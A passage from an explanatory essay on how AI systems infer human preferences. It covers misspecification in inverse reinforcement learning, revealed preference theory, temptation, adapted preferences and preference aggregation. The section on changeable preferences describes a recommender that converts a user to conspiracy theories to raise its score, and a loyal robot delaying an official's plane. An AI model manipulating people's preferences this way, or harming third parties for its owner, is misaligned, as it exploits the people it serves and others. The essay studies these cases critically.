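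The researchers also tried eight kinds of irrationality in small random worlds, including optimism, impatience and an illusion of control. Some degree of each kind made people more informative about what they wanted than perfect rationality did, except for a bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

This depends on the machine having the right model of the person. When it assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she never notices a bigger one further off. The machine then infers that the bigger reward is worth little to her.

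A roughly correct model was often good enough, though. A machine that knew which kind of bias a person had, but not how strong it was, still did much better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They haven't tried this with real people, who may find it hard to be short-sighted in exactly the way the robot expects.

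### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors in the model a machine can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the standard models, assuming the machine sees enough behaviour to know the person's whole policy.

If the machine assumes that people are perfectly rational, any mistake a person makes can lead it to infer the wrong reward function. A machine that uses the noisily rational model will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes, as long as in every situation she takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who would do better at the café but goes into the doughnut shop on most days doesn't meet this condition.

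A machine may also have to compare two imperfect policies, for instance when the best one is impossible. It can rank all policies correctly only if her mistakes follow the noisily rational formula exactly, though it can have the wrong β. With unlimited data, a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the whole reward function.

Errors about patience are much more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the machine is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, it may infer a reward function very different from the true one.

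To see why, suppose a reward function lends Harriet 1,000 points when she enters a room and takes back 1,099 points a step later. If γ is 0.91, the repayment counts as 0.91 × 1,099 ≈ 1,000 points, so the loan has no effect on what she does. A machine that assumes γ = 0.91 therefore can't tell whether her true reward includes the loan. If her real γ is 0.90, the loan is worth about 11 points. When everything else she cares about is worth a point or two, a machine that wrongly included the loan would conclude that she should spend all her time entering that room. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the loan is bigger.

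Skalse and Abate found that small errors in the machine's world model, or in its record of what the person does, cause the same problem. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning may never reliably reveal what people want unless combined with other evidence or cautious planning.

These theorems cover only the worst case, so inferences may still usually be good. Few people want anything like a huge loan on entering a room, and a machine whose prior excluded such rewards would avoid that particular mistake. This is probably why Chan and colleagues got good results even when the machine assumed the wrong degree of impatience. In their random worlds, it considered only 64 simple reward functions. It is difficult to exclude absurd rewards without also excluding the true one.

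Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied the same question in 2022 and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Like Schwarzer and colleagues, they found that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of that person can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

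The main condition is strong log-concavity, which requires the observed behaviour to become clearly less probable as the machine moves away from the best-fitting reward function. A choice between two drinks shows why this matters. Suppose β is 1 and the machine infers how much Harriet prefers tea from how often she picks it. If it thinks she picks tea 51 per cent of the time when the right figure is 50, its estimate of her preference is wrong by only 0.04 points. If it thinks 99.9 per cent when the right figure is 99, its estimate is wrong by 2.3 points, although the error in the percentage is slightly smaller. When someone almost always makes the same choice, a wide range of preferences explains it about equally well, so a tiny error in the percentage can move the machine's estimate from one end of that range to the other.

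Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't show whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring the error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for tea are almost equal, but a machine that maximises reward will always serve tea under the first and never under the second. A guarantee that two reward functions are close is therefore useful only if the gap it allows is smaller than the differences the person cares about.

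A machine may also misjudge what the person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's model of how the world works, which it treats as only partly revealed by behaviour. If Harriet never takes the bridge to work, she may dislike the view or think that the bridge is unsafe. Both explanations predict the same commute until somebody repairs the bridge, when she might start using it if safety was her concern.

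### People who are still finding out

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone new to a film service may watch a few comedies and documentaries before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. A system that treated all her choices alike would mistake her early experiments for settled tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, asked what a machine can infer from someone who is improving as it watches.

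They first assumed only that she learns well enough for her average loss per choice to shrink towards zero. The machine can then find out what is best for her by assuming that whatever she chose last is her favourite. Over time, she loses hardly more from its recommendations than she did from her own experiments. But no method can reliably learn how she values everything else. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never again show whether she would rather watch a comedy or a documentary.

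The machine can learn more if she stays noisily rational while her estimates of what she likes become accurate. It can then infer how much she likes each kind of film by counting her choices. If β is 1 and she ends up watching thrillers about 67 per cent of the time, comedies 24 per cent and documentaries 9 per cent, each kind is worth about 1 point more to her than the next. Her early experiments distort these figures, but their effect fades as she makes more choices. This works only if she keeps watching the occasional documentary even after she knows she would prefer a thriller.

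## Whether choices show what is good for people

Suppose the film service overcomes these difficulties and can explain every choice its subscriber makes. It can tell that she likes thrillers, and that she often watches a third one at midnight when she had meant to go to bed. Explaining her choices doesn't settle whether the service should give her more of what she chooses. Economists and philosophers were arguing about that question long before anyone tried to teach preferences to machines.

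### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without mentioning pleasure or satisfaction, which nobody could measure. He required only that their choices be consistent. If Harriet buys a basket of tea when she could have afforded a basket of coffee, she shouldn't buy the coffee on another day when she could afford the tea. Economists later proved that if her purchases also avoid longer cycles, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, she behaves as if she were maximising a utility function, and they showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

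The older models start with preferences and derive choices from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats preferences as a formal way to represent them. In the strictest version, "Harriet prefers tea" just means that she chooses it. Samuelson may have been less strict than his reputation suggests. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) argues that from about mid-1938 Samuelson supported an approach that kept utility as a ranking of options.

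The economist Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people often follow moral rules and social conventions instead of their own preferences. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent because they feel they owe it to each other, anyone who equates choice with preference has to conclude that neither wanted the shorter sentence.

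Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as a person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a guest who is too polite to take the last apple takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. A robot that didn't account for manners would infer that she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, and would have to treat one of her choices as a mistake.

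The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a different objection, that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example from another philosopher, Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli even though they have opposite preferences. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed.

Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Voters care who wins an election, but no single voter picks the winner. A defender of revealed preference can say that a voter would pick a certain candidate if the decision were hers, much as Russell counts both actual and hypothetical choices. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction, and that making this prediction requires assumptions about what she has in mind.

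*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that beliefs matter but uses them only to describe the options. On this account, Tony chose from the restaurants he thought were open, and Pizza Vesuvio wasn't one of them. His preferences can still be nothing more than patterns in his choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that beliefs usually come in degrees. Suppose someone suspects that an apple is made of wax. If a real apple is worth 2 to her and a wax one −10, she should take it only if she thinks the chance of wax is below one in six. Predicting her choice therefore requires knowing how likely she thinks wax is, as well as which options she believes she has.

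This dispute matters less for Russell's machines than for economists, because his machines treat choices as evidence of preferences in people's heads and can infer beliefs at the same time. But Hausman also points out that preferring something is not the same as believing it is better for oneself, and this does affect the machines. Someone may want a party to win an election while being sure, and right, that the result will make no difference to her own life.

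### Temptation

Milli describes a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but sometimes gives in and eats them. A robot that treated each biscuit eaten as evidence of what the dieter wanted might move the packet to the kitchen table to help.

To study such cases, Milli uses a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. A person first chooses a menu, for example by picking a restaurant, and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment value c(x), which is what it is worth to her before she feels tempted, and a temptation value t(x). At the table, she picks the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). When she chooses the restaurant, she values its menu A at

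U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. The last term is the cost of having temptation around. Here are two hypotheses about Harriet:

| | Cake tempts her | Salad tempts her |
|---|---|---|
| Salad: commitment + temptation | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Cake: commitment + temptation | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Her choice when both are on the menu | cake | cake |
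| Value of a menu with only salad | 5 | 2 |
| Value of a menu with only cake | 2 | 5 |
| Value of a menu with both | 2 | 3 |

Under both hypotheses she orders cake, but under the first she would rather eat where there isn't any. Milli proved that however many meals a machine observes, another set of menu preferences always explains them equally well and reverses the order of the commitment values. So even a machine that knows people face temptation can't use what they consume to learn what they wanted beforehand.

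The machine can learn this by asking a person which menus they prefer. With 10 dishes there are 1,023 possible menus, but the value of each depends only on the dish the person would order and the most tempting dish on the menu. The menus therefore have at most 55 different values, and the machine needs far fewer questions than the number of menus suggests. This result assumes that the person makes no errors in answering.

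Russell discusses a similar case in *Human Compatible*. If Harriet says she wishes she didn't want cake so much, he argues, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it, and she wants her behaviour to follow that preference more closely. This argument fits his definition of preferences as choices between whole lives, since someone comparing two lives on film isn't tempted by the cake. But it also assumes that her calmer judgement is the better one. That assumption is usually plausible for biscuits, but a person can also make a harsh plan out of anxiety and be right to abandon it.

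### People who have learned to expect little

A machine might notice the conflict in someone who is tempted, but someone who has adapted to hardship may have no conflicting wish to notice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people's preferences adjust to what is available to them. For example, a woman who has never had the chance to study may sincerely not want to.

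A machine that satisfies such preferences can make the original injustice worse. Suppose it has one hot meal to give away. A man who is used to eating well would mind missing it by 5 points, while a woman who has often gone hungry would mind by only 2, because she has taught herself not to care much. If the machine goes by these numbers, it gives the meal to the man.

Some researchers propose that machines should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This would help if the woman simply didn't know what studying is like, as would Russell's two films. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people can have adapted preferences without lacking any information. If hardship has changed what she values, she will judge both films by those values.

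The machine could instead decide what is good for her, but this is dangerous because it would need a standard for which of her preferences to discount, and a contented person with simple tastes can look a lot like a deprived one. A more modest policy would be to offer her a real chance to study and see what she does. This policy assumes that her choice is better evidence when she has more options, though the offer may also change what she wants.

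### Duty and care for others

Suppose a woman visits her father in hospital every evening, although she is exhausted. In *Human Compatible*, Russell models this kind of care by adding part of another person's wellbeing to her own:

what she maximises = her own wellbeing + C × his wellbeing

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to visit a man in hospital. If the visit lowers her welfare by 3 points and raises his by 5, she will go whenever C, the weight she gives his welfare relative to her own, is above 0.6. A machine that assumed she went for her own enjoyment would infer that she likes hospitals.

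Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name Russell among those who aim to satisfy people's preferences about what is best for themselves alone. This isn't quite fair, because his definition of preferences covers everything a person might care about. But the broader the definition, the less a person's preferences have to do with their own good. Suppose a tired woman wants to go to the hospital every evening. A machine that realised her preferences would drive her there, while one that promoted her wellbeing might tell her to stay at home. Russell's first principle favours driving her. I think most people would want that from an assistant, though they might also want it to tell her she looks tired.

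Duty is harder to represent with a reward function. Someone may keep a promise to a friend who has died, when nobody's wellbeing depends on it. A reward function that scores one state at a time can't reward keeping the promise unless the state includes a record of it, so a machine whose world model leaves out promises will attribute the choice to some other reward.

### Preferences that a machine can change

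A machine that learns what people want may also be able to change what they want. Russell raises this concern about algorithms that make users more predictable, and warns more generally that a machine trained to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when this happens. Russell is one of the co-authors. In their model, θₜ is a person's state of mind at step t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state of mind comes with its own reward function. A recommender system that counts clicks as they happen is in effect maximising

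Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

so it scores each action a by the preferences the person has at that moment. These depend partly on what the system has already shown her.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one scores 100. Over ten steps, showing him one every time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The system's highest-scoring policy is to convert him whenever it has more than two steps left.

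If the system scores everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, it won't try to interest him in conspiracy theories he doesn't already care about. But if he already believes in them, it will keep showing them to him indefinitely, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot with the same objective might encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when treatment began.

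Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either gave the machine a reason to influence people in ways they might object to, or was so restrictive that the machine's best policy in many situations was to do nothing. Making the machine plan less far ahead removes some of its reasons to influence people but can create others.

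They also argue that the numbers alone may not show which influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob is a child who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. The scores could be the same, but many parents would think the influence was good for him.

Russell suggests in *Human Compatible* that a machine could consider which processes people would want to shape their preferences. Someone might be glad to have her views changed by travel or by long discussion with thoughtful people, without knowing what she will think afterwards, and still object to having them changed by an algorithm that maximizes clicks. This works well in Bob's case, since few people would approve of what the system did to him. It works less well for someone whose upbringing taught her to approve of the process that shaped her. Carroll and colleagues don't expect a complete solution, but they point out that people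 manage to help each other acceptably without one.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. They criticise four widely held views:

1. People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
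3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Their main objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. If Harriet chooses one job over another, a machine that knows only her ranking can't tell whether she was thinking of honesty, money or her children, so it may wrongly predict how she would rank a third job. Sometimes her values don't produce a ranking at all. If she has to choose between a poor life in a democracy and a secure one in a country without political freedom, she may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either.

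They would therefore align an AI system with standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, who doesn't assume she knows what someone wants, doesn't pretend that a hard choice is easy, lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. Developers already do some of this. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally enjoy them.

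For a narrow task such as buying groceries, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function is good enough, because people are generally willing to trade price against quality. They also accept that an assistant must learn what each user wants. Most methods for inferring preferences would therefore remain useful, but the inferred preferences would no longer determine what the machine should do.

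A defender of Russell could reply that his definition of preferences already covers this. If people would rather live with assistants that are honest and respect their autonomy, a machine that satisfies their preferences will be that kind of assistant. I find this reply convincing when people's preferences are settled, but less so for Bob, whose preferences before and after his conversion call for opposite actions. The machine needs some way to decide between them, and a standard for good assistants at least provides one.

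But people write these standards, and they can forget things when they do, just as Alice forgot about lava. An assistant that followed "respect the user's autonomy" to the letter might stand by while a confused user deleted the only copy of her thesis. It would do better to treat the standard as evidence of what the people who wrote it wanted, which is the idea behind inverse reward design. The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doesn't rule this out.

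### Many people who want different things

A machine that serves only its owner can harm other people. In Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Harriet has double-booked her wedding anniversary and a meeting with the secretary-general, so her loyal robot arranges to delay the secretary-general's plane. A robot that cared equally about everyone might neglect Harriet instead. After her long day at work, it tells her to make her own dinner because people in another country need its help more. Russell doubts that anyone would buy that robot.

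He nevertheless starts from the view that everyone's preferences count. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person maximises expected utility, the machine does too, and it always agrees with any preference that everybody shares, then it must maximise a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. His theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Andrew Critch and Russell showed that when beliefs differ, an arrangement that everyone would accept in advance gives more weight over time to the people whose predictions come true.

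Adding up people's preferences is awkward when those preferences concern other people. If Alice values Bob's wellbeing half as much as her own, the machine will count his wellbeing one and a half times, so people with many friends get more than people with none. If she enjoys his suffering, the machine has some reason to hurt him. Russell follows Harsanyi in thinking that the machine should ignore such malicious preferences. He is less sure about envy and pride, which also depend on others having less, because they make up so much of what people want.

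Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the whole project because people's preferences may be incomplete, and because comparing preferences between people requires a moral judgement that utility theory doesn't supply. They add that working out the best plan for everyone is computationally intractable, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial machine, and that one system with so much power would probably serve its creators.

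Developers already combine preferences when they train one reward model on many people's comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins even though most people rank A first. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the rule ignores how strongly people feel. If A is an insulting joke that a few people find very hurtful, their votes count no more than those of people who barely care.

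Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have people negotiate standards for each kind of system instead of adding up their preferences. Copyright holders might get a veto over a model that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy reading them. The people most exposed to a harm might get the most say about it. If negotiations fail, each group can often run its own system, provided it does little harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest using standards that people would agree on if they negotiated, which would greatly reduce the need for actual negotiation.

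This is more realistic than a single machine that plans for everyone, and people may well find it easier to agree on a few rules than on how to rank every outcome. But somebody still has to infer what people would agree to from what they say and do, which raises all the difficulties of inferring preferences. Bargaining also favours those who can most easily walk away. A woman who has learned to expect little may accept a poor bargain as readily as she accepts missing a meal, and neither a weighted sum nor a negotiated standard will correct for that unless somebody asks why she wants so little.
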